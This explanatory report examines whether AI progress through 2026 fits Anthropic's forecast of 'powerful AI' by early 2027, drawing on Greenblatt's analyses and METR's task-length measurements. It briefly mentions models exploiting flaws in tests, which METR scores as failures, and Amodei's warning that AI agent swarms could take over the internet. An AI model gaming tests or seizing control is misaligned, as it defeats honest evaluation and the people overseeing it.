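# Is AI progress in 2025 and 2026 on track for powerful AI by early 2027?

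## What did Anthropic forecast, and what would count as it coming true?

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, told the United States government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The term roughly means a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of fast copies. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, examined the forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* in November 2025. He knew of no other AI company with an official date for such a system, although OpenAI had just announced a goal of automated AI research by March 2028. Anthropic's forecast period has now begun, and on the most generous reading it ends at the end of June 2027.

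A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. An agent is a model that has been given tools and a goal and takes many steps without a person directing each one. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The same model can score very differently depending on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test.

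### The definition of powerful AI

The term "powerful AI" comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He prefers it to the more common "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he considers imprecise and full of science-fiction associations. His definition has six parts.

The first concerns intelligence, by which he means a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which include biology, mathematics, programming and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. No Nobel Prize exists for mathematics, computer science or engineering, so the comparison is partly figurative and plainly means as good as the best people in the field, or better.

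Second, the system has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, sound, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments, and give people instructions or take instructions from them. Amodei adds the demanding condition that the system do all this more skilfully than the most capable humans in the world. The bar therefore covers ordinary computer work as well as science, so a model that proved a famous conjecture but mishandled a week's purchasing would not meet it.

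Third, the system is autonomous. It accepts tasks that take hours, days or weeks and carries them out as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary. Greenblatt points out that these durations could refer to how long the tasks would take an experienced human or how long the AI works unsupervised. The second reading sets a much higher standard, because a system that works for a week at ten times human speed does about ten weeks of human work.

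The system has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computing resources used to train the model can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based that speed on the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, though the physical world may slow them down. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated the definition almost word for word and asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing around 2027.

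The version that Anthropic (2025) gave the government is shorter and slightly easier to satisfy. It lists four properties: intellect, interfaces, autonomy and control of physical equipment. It changes "smarter than" a Nobel Prize winner to "matching or exceeding" and omits the millions of copies, their speed and the comparison with the world's most capable people, but it keeps the phrase "country of geniuses". Greenblatt considered and rejected the view that the forecast therefore concerns a weaker system at the lower end of a range, on the grounds that the two descriptions are close and Anthropic's public statements would be rather misleading if it had a much weaker system in mind. That seems right, since "country of geniuses" makes little sense without the copies.

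### The wordings of the date

Anthropic and its leaders have worded their forecasts in several ways, which imply quite different probabilities. In the 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and added in the same sentence that it could take much longer. This puts 2026 at the early end of a range, which is consistent with giving it a one-in-ten chance.

In its formal submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 6 March 2025, Anthropic was nearly as guarded, writing that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Strictly, no outcome could refute this, because "as soon as" sets no latest date, and even the period named runs to the end of 2027. But in the introduction, Anthropic stated flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt took that sentence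 to imply perhaps an 80% chance by January 2029, and so probably a fairly high chance by the middle of 2027. He thought it could also be consistent with a chance of only about 25% by early 2027.

The forecast that people usually quote comes from the web page where Anthropic announced the submission: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic attributes this expectation to Amodei's essay, but the essay does not contain it. "Expect" normally means more likely than not, and "early 2027" cuts more than half a year off the period in the submission. The difference probably isn't careless editing, because Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told *Politico* that month that systems of this kind "will be built" in late 2026 or early 2027. Willison, a programmer who copied the passage to his blog, wrote that he tends to ignore such statements from AI companies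 because they are raising money and trying to influence policy, but that he took this one more seriously because of Clark's record as a writer. Those incentives are a reason to doubt the forecast, but the forecast is still definite.

In September 2025 Clark confirmed that Anthropic still held roughly this view. He said a system matching Amodei's definition would be buildable at the end of 2026, and many copies of it would be running in 2027. He thought things were "pretty well on track", which is again weaker than "we expect". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had noticed that Anthropic's posts stopped mentioning the firm date for a while, and the only recent reference they found was Clark's remark. Greenblatt knew of no public sign that the company had moved to a later date, and of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and Clark who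 expected powerful AI so soon.

Amodei's statements during 2026 are looser. In January he saw a "decent chance" that powerful AI was as little as one to two years away and a very strong chance that it would come within the next few years, though he thought it could also be considerably further off. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the "scaling laws" hold "for only a year or two longer". These laws are the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers add computing power.

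Amodei's June phrase seems to move his date back by some months without withdrawing it. One to two years from June 2026 is June 2027 to June 2028, and June 2027 is the latest month that could be called early 2027. The January phrase covered January 2027 to January 2028, so the range moved five months in five months, as it would if he had just repeated the phrase. His confidence rose from a decent chance to "likely", but on the condition that a trend lasts that long. Because the statement was conditional and came in an essay about regulation, it shouldn't be treated as a considered forecast. Still, if he had firmly expected powerful AI by March 2027, he probably would not have written in June that it needed another year or two.

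Anthropic is not known to have restated or withdrawn the forecast between October and early December 2026, in its share-offering documents or elsewhere. An obvious place to do so was the prospectus for its share sale, called an S-1, which it made public on 26 October 2026. A company is legally liable for what it tells investors in an S-1. The prospectus treats fast progress as a business risk. According to the Associated Press account in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026), Anthropic warned that AI now contributes to its own research and that progress could outrun the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the core of the business plan. None of these statements includes a date for powerful AI.

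The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to answer questions about the prospectus, citing the quiet-period rules that restrict what a company may say before it sells shares, so we can infer little from its silence. The nearest thing to a new date is Amodei's warning in September 2026, also reported by Boston 25 News, that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. That points to March to September 2027. However, the warning concerns a single dangerous capability, and a system could have it and still fall well short of a Nobel Prize winner in biology.

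### Greenblatt's three tests

"Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is hard to check, so Greenblatt asked what work a system fitting that description could take over, and identified three kinds.

- AI research and development. The system could advance AI without human help, at least about as fast as AI would progress with human labour. Greenblatt assumes a fixed supply of data and computing power, so the system need not gather new data from the physical world, and it may occasionally ask people how to settle a trade-off between priorities.
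- Scientific research that people can do remotely. In most relevant fields, once it had enough context, the system could do all or nearly all of the remote work of any one company or laboratory, or at least of the large majority of them.
- White-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The system could do the vast majority of these. There would also be enough copies to take over a substantial share of such work in America at one time; Greenblatt suggests more than 25%, with a question mark.

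All three are tests of capability. They could be met before any employer has laid off staff, and without enough computing power to automate every laboratory or office at once. An ordinary labour market in the summer of 2027 would therefore not refute the forecast. This agrees with Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that many of the social consequences could take a few years longer than the technology.

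Greenblatt would consider the forecast clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot do any of the three. He takes "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year, so waiting until July gives Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. Powerful AI as he defines it would pass all three tests, so his rule does not settle the case of a system that passes only one or two. That case is plausible because AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research first. A system could do so in the spring of 2027 while still doing poorly at the desk work of a pharmacology laboratory. The forecast would then be wrong as worded, but perhaps by only months, since automated research might soon close the gap.

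The first test matters most, both because it may be passed first and because it is easier to judge. Greenblatt expects that at least employees of AI companies could judge it fairly easily, whereas the other two are messier because a system needs time to learn what a given job requires and new technology spreads slowly. As of October 2026, AI had not passed the first test. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, as something AI cannot yet do.

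In May 2026, Clark put numbers on almost the same thing. He gave a 30% chance by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, that a system could train a more powerful successor with no human involved, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. It is unclear whether "by 2027" includes the year 2027. But if Greenblatt is right that powerful AI could automate AI research, then powerful AI cannot be more likely than such a system by the same date, so Clark's probability of powerful AI by early 2027 should be at most 30%. In March 2025 he had said that powerful AI systems "will be built" by then. Clark's 2026 forecast is better evidence of a retreat than Amodei's phrase about a year or two, because it gives probabilities.

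One objection to the first two tests is that a system might surpass every person in a large company and still lack the variety of thinking they have as a group. It could then fill any single job but not run a research organisation by itself. Greenblatt mentions this possibility and sets it aside, because a "country" of geniuses suggests something at least as resourceful as a company. Anthropic has never said whether the system must match the whole group or only surpass each member. If it meant the latter, the first two tests would be too strict, but the third would still apply.

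### What remains open to dispute

Anthropic uses the verbs "emerge" and "be built" in its forecasts, never "release". Greenblatt accepts that a company could fulfil the forecast by having powerful AI in early 2027 without releasing it. He expects strong public evidence soon afterwards, either because the company releases the system or one close to it, or because outsiders learn of it in some other way. This is reasonable, but it makes a verdict in July 2027 based only on released models provisional. Clark's "buildable" is easier to satisfy than "built", since a company might be able to build a system and choose not to. His version also puts the many copies at some point in 2027, possibly after Greenblatt's cutoff. On that reading, a single qualifying model in early 2027 would count strongly in the forecast's favour, even if the many copies weren't running until the autumn.

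Someone could also claim success too early by judging only the fields where AI does best. AI progress is uneven, and mathematics and programming suit it well because a computer can check much of the work. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, which is one of his own examples of what powerful AI can do. But both the essay and the submission require the level of a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, and the essay's list includes writing novels. A result in mathematics, however remarkable, is evidence for only one item on that list. It would be evidence for the rest only if the same model, without special preparation, did comparably well in biology or engineering.

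The probability is the hardest part of Anthropic's forecast to pin down. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, while "could" and "pretty well on track" might mean anything above 25%. Greenblatt assumed about 50% for the sake of argument, and noted that a well-judged 50% forecast fails half the time, so one failure should not count too heavily against the people who made it. On that assumption, a success would raise Anthropic's credibility far more than a failure would lower it. Suppose someone initially trusts two forecasters equally, one who gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving in time and one who gives it 6%, Greenblatt's own figure. The odds between them then shift by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If powerful AI does not arrive in time, that ratio is 94 to 50, and trust in the sceptic rises from 50% to 65%. If it does, the ratio is 50 to 6, and trust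 in the optimist rises from 50% to 89%.

A failed forecast would raise trust in the sceptic to only 56% if Anthropic meant a 25% chance, but to 82% if it meant 80%. The vaguer the claim, the less anyone can learn from the result, which is why Greenblatt wished that Anthropic had been more precise and had also said what it expected to see along the way. He still thinks that if the date passes without powerful AI, those who made the prediction should admit it was wrong and change their views.

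## What would AI have had to do during 2026 for the date to hold?

Greenblatt knew of only one dated prediction from Anthropic about the steps toward powerful AI, which was Amodei's March 2025 prediction of how much code AI would write. He therefore built a schedule himself in his November 2025 analysis for Redwood Research. He supposed that training of powerful AI would finish at the start of March 2027, assumed fairly smooth progress until then, and worked backwards to what AI should be able to do at several dates in 2026. This timeline is his reconstruction of Anthropic's view, and the company may never have held it in this form.

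### From AI 2027 to the milestone timeline

He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes month by month how a fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its research. By early 2026, the company's algorithms improve 50% faster with the agents' help, and each generation of agents helps build the next. In March 2027 the company has a "superhuman coder", which does the work of its best engineers faster and more cheaply. Next comes a "superhuman AI researcher", which does the same for the rest of AI research, and then a "superhuman remote worker", which does the same for remote jobs in general.

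Greenblatt placed powerful AI halfway between the superhuman researcher and the superhuman remote worker, a point that the scenario reaches in September 2027. He believed that Anthropic's leaders expected roughly this course of events. Even if they didn't, he thought powerful AI could hardly arrive by early 2027 unless AI first greatly accelerated AI research.

Greenblatt had to shorten the scenario's timeline for two reasons. Powerful AI had to arrive in March 2027, six months earlier than in the scenario, and he estimated that real AI in October 2025 was about four months behind, at the level the scenario gives for June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from that level to powerful AI in September 2027, but October 2025 to March 2027 is only 17 months, about 60% as long. The scenario's six months between the superhuman coder and powerful AI shrink to about three and a half, so AI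 has to take over research engineering completely by late 2026. Greenblatt filled in the earlier dates by assuming that progress speeds up along the way, and he says he used some personal judgement for the exact numbers.

| Date | Engineering tasks that AI completes inside an AI company | Engineering speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (start) | About half of tasks that take 1.5 hours | 1.3x |
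| March 2026 | Most tasks that take a day | 1.8x |
| June 2026 | Most two-week tasks, and nearly all that take a day or two | Almost 3x |
| September 2026 | Most tasks that take many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks | About 5x |
| December 2026 | All research engineering | Full automation |
| February 2027 | All AI research, including engineering | Full automation |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Full automation |
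| **Greenblatt's own forecast for December 2026** | **Most tasks that take nearly a day** | **1.75x** |

The task lengths are the time a competent engineer with the right skills, but no special knowledge of the task, would need. The tasks are a random sample of the company's engineering work. An engineering speed-up of 3x means AI help is worth as much to the company as having its engineers do everything three times faster, including design and meetings. It doesn't mean that output triples, because output also depends on things like computing power.

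Greenblatt gave examples of the milestones. In March 2026 AI would usually be able to make the company's training code significantly more efficient, through improvements that take experts a few days, and people would write very little code by hand. In June it would usually be able to write production-ready software for running DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model, on Amazon's Trainium chips. By September, with a little management, it could do the job of a junior research engineer, although it would still fail at many tasks that only the best engineers can finish in a week. In October or November it would usually complete huge projects that are easy to check, such as rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language from scratch in C without loss of performance.

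The schedule requires task length to grow much faster than it has so far. Going from 1.5 hours to an eight-hour day between October and March requires task length to double about every two months. Going from one working day to ten between March and June requires it to double in less than a month. METR, a research group that times skilled people on software tasks and then tests AI on the same tasks, puts the long-run doubling time at about seven months. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a recent doubling time of four months, which is still more than four times as long as the schedule requires between March and June.

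If powerful AI arrives at the end of June 2027, the latest date that fits the forecast, the scenario only needs to shrink to about three-quarters of its length. Full automation of research engineering then moves to about mid-February 2027, and the September milestone moves to November 2026. So the absence of fully automated engineering in early December 2026 would not by itself rule out the forecast. But even on this later schedule, AI should already be completing most tasks that take many months and speeding up engineers about fivefold.

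The timeline is not an especially demanding version of Anthropic's view. Greenblatt reasoned that if Anthropic gave powerful AI more than a 50% chance of arriving by early 2027, it must also have given it a substantial chance, presumably over 25%, of arriving before October 2026. Progress should then have been about as likely to run ahead of the timeline as behind it.

### Why Greenblatt gave the forecast a 6% chance

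Greenblatt himself expected AI in December 2026 to look much like the timeline's AI in March 2026, so real progress would take fourteen months to cover what the timeline covers in five. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, which he still called high enough to be very concerning, and thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years.

Greenblatt's main reason was that existing trends point to a later date. The METR trend implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* used the same trend to estimate a little under 20 hours, then raised the guess to 24 in case growth had sped up. All of these figures are far short of full automation of research engineering. Other benchmarks gave him a similar impression. He thought models would take another year or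 more to get nearly the highest possible score on the standard coding tests, and that automating a company's engineering would probably take at least another year after that.

He also thought that benchmarks overstate how well AI does at real work. METR's tasks are easy to check, while work inside a company is often messy and depends on a large existing codebase. He guessed that a model's time horizon on internal tasks was about half its METR figure, so his forecast treats a 16-hour METR horizon as one working day. He was unsure that the ratio would stay at a half, since companies might narrow the gap by training models on their own code. The benchmark is also generous because it compares AI with good engineers, while full automation requires beating the best ones at the hardest tasks. AI has often needed more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them.

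The remaining gaps may also be slow to close. Most tasks of moderate length don't need every skill an engineer has, so AI could complete many of them and still lack some rare ability that full automation requires. Greenblatt expected a long tail of such abilities, some particularly hard to train. AI help with research would shorten this stage, but he doubted it would eliminate it.

Finally, a system that automates engineering is not yet powerful AI. It would still have to choose and interpret experiments, and then reach the same level in biology, writing and office work. If automated engineering leads quickly to automated AI research, these steps might take only months. Greenblatt was sympathetic to that possibility but thought a gap of more than a year, perhaps one to four years, was reasonably likely. Even if AI had fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, he would have put the chance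 of powerful AI by early 2027 below 50%. This doubt doesn't depend on the METR trend, so evidence that task lengths are growing faster than he assumed would rebut only part of his argument.

### The objections he considered

Greenblatt argued that a large engineering speed-up produces only a modest AI progress speed-up, in reply to the objection that AI will accelerate its own development well before it can do all the engineering, so that progress outruns any past trend. The AI progress speed-up is how many times faster capabilities improve than they would without AI's help. It is smaller than the engineering speed-up because engineering is only part of research labour. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and a good part of AI progress comes from larger training runs rather than from research.

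He estimated this roughly, using values he considered generous to the other side. If engineers become X times faster, research labour as a whole becomes X^0.7 times faster, and raising that result to the power 0.6 gives the speed-up in research. A fourfold engineering speed-up thus makes labour about 2.6 times faster and research about 1.8 times faster. Overall progress becomes about 1.5 times faster, because part of it comes from larger training runs. He thought even a tenfold engineering speed-up might make AI progress only about 70% faster.

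The milestone timeline has an engineering speed-up of almost 3x in June, which on these numbers makes AI progress about 1.4 times faster, but its task lengths grow about seven times faster than METR's long-run trend. Greenblatt knew of this mismatch and, to be fair to Anthropic, gave the timeline larger speed-ups than he would expect at each level of capability. For the date to hold, AI help would therefore have to speed up research far more than he believed it would, or progress would have to accelerate for some other reason. An outside group reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's development pace had doubled, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), but even a doubling would not be enough to meet the date.

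Another possible source is faster-than-exponential growth, where each doubling takes less time than the one before. This is somewhat plausible, because a person who can manage a six-month project can usually manage a twelve-month one too. Greenblatt accepted that such a curve could fit the historical data. But to automate engineering by the end of 2026, almost all of the acceleration would have to happen within the next two doublings, as horizons grew from about two hours to about eight. A plain exponential fitted the data better and with fewer assumptions.

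Some people expected the acceleration to come from reinforcement learning, which they thought companies had not yet scaled up properly. Others expected a breakthrough in algorithms. Greenblatt replied to both, in part, that the existing trend already includes the effect of substantial advances. He thought breakthroughs big enough to break the trend happen about once in ten years, at least in the automation of software engineering. At that rate, the chance of one between November 2025 and March 2027 is about 12%. It would also have to come early enough and be large enough, so his 6% looks reasonable if, as he believed, the date probably requires a breakthrough.

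Greenblatt had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trends altogether. Eighteen months earlier, AI agents could barely do software engineering, and by late 2025 they were fairly good at many kinds. Companies had not yet made a serious effort to train AI for long tasks, and it might improve quickly once they did. On this view, another eighteen months could be enough to automate engineering, and a line drawn through a few years of METR data is weak evidence against it. Greenblatt conceded that the trend had a short record and that people may have noticed it only because it happened to fit. This was one reason he gave a 15% chance that engineering would speed up by more than 10x by the end of 2026, though his central forecast was 1.75x.

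### How he would have changed his mind

Greenblatt said in advance what he would conclude if June 2026 matched the timeline, with engineers working about three times faster and AI usually completing tasks of several weeks. He would expect a speed-up of more than 10x by the end of 2026 and give full automation of AI research a 20% chance before May 2027. He would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to only about 15%, and would put it at 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start of 2031. He added that he had thought less about powerful AI than about automated research.

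These numbers imply that much of his 6% comes from scenarios in which AI progress looked unremarkable in June 2026. He didn't say how likely he thought it was that progress would be on schedule in June, but suppose it was 15%, the same as his figure for a tenfold speed-up by December. Then only about two of the six percentage points come from scenarios that meet the June milestone, and the rest come from scenarios in which progress jumps later. Missing the milestone would lower his estimate only to about 4%. It should lower Anthropic's estimate much further if the company's confidence depended on smooth progress.

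Greenblatt thought that if 2026 went as he expected, it would "pretty dramatically falsify" Anthropic's perspective. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the timeline, he would expect powerful AI sooner than before, while Anthropic should probably expect it later.

In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, to a little under 30%. AI could by then often complete very large software projects if the results were easy to check, which is close to what the timeline had scheduled for October or November. But in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, he put the engineering speed-up at the start of 2026 at only about 1.4x, hardly above the timeline's figure for the previous October. By his estimates, then, capabilities were ahead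 of the table's schedule but the speed-up was not, and the speed-up matters more for the date because it is supposed to drive the acceleration. Kokotajlo also brought his forecast forward that spring, but his median date for AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give it up was still mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

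### Amodei's prediction about code

Amodei's own intermediate prediction is easier to check. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest, and that it might be writing "essentially all" of it within twelve months, by March 2026. Only the 90% claim was a definite forecast. He expected programmers to still decide what a program should do and settle its overall design.

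He didn't say whose code he meant. A little over seven months after the prediction, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt gave him the benefit of the doubt and counted only Anthropic's code. From public statements and private conversations with employees, Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. The company-wide share was also closer to 90% if you count every useful script, including those that people run once and throw away, but most people wouldn't include those in the code a company writes.

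Amodei nevertheless told Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, though not uniformly. Greenblatt was less troubled by the missed date than by Anthropic's failure to correct the claim clearly, because the company might treat its forecast of powerful AI the same way.

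By May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, according to Anthropic. Before February 2025 the share had been in the low single digits. The company says its leaders' higher figure of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code. It considers the 80% figure conservative because its attribution method misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. The true share of merged code may therefore have reached 90% by May 2026, but the forecast was still wrong about September 2025.

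The prediction about essentially all code came closer to being true. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) wrote in May that the vast majority of people he met at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now coded entirely through AI. Those people are not typical of the world's programmers, and the prediction looks considerably worse if Amodei meant the whole software industry. At Anthropic, however, the change in working habits that the milestone timeline placed in March 2026 had largely happened by May.

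The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much more engineers get done. AI makes code quick to write, so people use it to produce a lot of code that wasn't worth writing before, such as a web page for viewing the results of one experiment. This raises AI's share while adding little value. In autumn 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of Anthropic's merged code, employees reported that it made them only 20 to 40% faster. Greenblatt guessed that even a 90% share would mean a speed-up of less than 2x. A reader objected that Anthropic's engineers are still responsible for the quality of what they merge, so a 90% share should make them at least four times as productive.

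That objection does not account for the rest of an engineer's job. Suppose an engineer spends half of each week writing code, and AI takes over 90% of the writing without using any of the engineer's time. The remaining work fills 55% of the week, so the speed-up is about 1.8x. If AI wrote every line, the speed-up would be 2x. To reach the 3x of June 2026, AI would have to save two-thirds of engineers' total working time, including time spent on design, review and debugging. Checking AI's code also takes time, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

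The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll, its research staff estimated their own gain at around 4x, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The difference matters a great deal for the forecast. Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a genuine fourfold gain would radically shorten his timelines.

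## Has the length of tasks that agents complete grown fast enough?

The milestone timeline also gives dates by which AI should complete tasks of certain lengths, which outsiders can check without relying on self-reports from Anthropic's staff. METR's tests, the main evidence, put AI roughly on schedule in March 2026 and well ahead of Greenblatt's own forecast. To stay on schedule, task length would then have to grow tenfold by June, and METR found no convincing sign of that.

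### How METR measures task length

METR's main figure for each model is its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they can complete.

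METR first collects a set of tasks. The current set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. A task must also be a single piece of work that is hard to divide among several people. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But debugging a complex system can be one long task, because each repair exposes a new fault.

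METR then pays people with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study from the University of California, Berkeley, reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's figure instead.

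Next, METR puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task, more than a thousand runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test, and normally mark these as failures. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's success to the length of the task:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that p falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the values of t at which p is 50% and 80%.

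METR calculates each model's horizon without using its release date, then plots the horizons against release dates. The exponential growth on its well-known chart is therefore a finding, not an assumption built into the method. Nguyen and Fithian criticise several parts of the method but do not dispute the growth.

### Why the 50% and 80% figures differ so much

METR gives Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in March 2026, a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at only about 4 hours. On METR's curve, a fourfold gap means that each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, from 4 to 1 at 4 hours (80%) to 2 to 1 at 8 hours (67%) and 1 to 1 at 16 hours (50%). If the curve held for much shorter tasks, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them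 would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Success rates fall this slowly because the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for AI. For example, METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined difficulty, a model would go from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing at a single length, and the two horizons would be almost the same.

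The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus thinks using a 50% success rate makes AI look better than it is. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls 50% a low bar and points out that the chart for 80% success has the same general shape but much lower values. He is right that the bar is low, since few employers would want an engineer who fails half the time. But METR finds very similar trends at both success rates, so the choice has much less effect on how fast AI appears to be improving.

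### The measurements from 2023 to 2026

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
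| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (date of test) | At least 16 hours |

The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 table. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from following random variation too closely. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. This matters little for the forecast, because if task length doubles every four months, a 20% cut delays any milestone by less than six weeks.

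The speed of growth matters much more, and published estimates of it differ by more than a factor of two. The seven-month figure comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and is based on six years of models. METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 when it introduced the larger set of tasks in January. Anthropic's June figure of four months lies between the two. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies task length by about 3.3, a four-month doubling time by 8, and an 89-day doubling time by 17.

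Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date, because growth was faster after 2024 than before. But starting the trend in 2024 has a weakness, because it includes some gains that were easier to make. Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, and estimated the relationship from the data instead. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024.

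Starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoids this problem, because its time horizon was already past 30 minutes. From that model to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months, or every 4.3 months if the March correction took the full 20% off the later figure. Four months is therefore a better basis for extrapolation than 89 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled four times in thirteen months, or once every three months and a little, but the last two measurements are much less precise.

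*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for the length of tasks Claude Opus 4.6 can complete runs from 5 to 66 hours. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier, the low end would mean that task length doubled about every five months, and the high end about every two. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

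Growth may also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, estimates from the January data that time horizons are growing roughly tenfold per year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027. The post argues that when reinforcement learning used only a small share of a company's computing power, the company could expand it far faster than its total supply. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. If this is right, even a four-month doubling time may be too fast to assume for the months before March 2027.

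### What the trend implies for March 2027

METR tested Mythos Preview in March and published the result in May. The model had already reached the figures Greenblatt forecast for the end of 2026, 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80%. On this measure, progress came about nine months earlier than he predicted, which is a large error for a forecast that covered only thirteen months.

If he was right to halve METR's figure for work inside an AI company, 16 hours becomes eight, or one working day, and AI met the March 2026 milestone on time. But even half may be too high. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October 2026, seven months later, the company's agents completed only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

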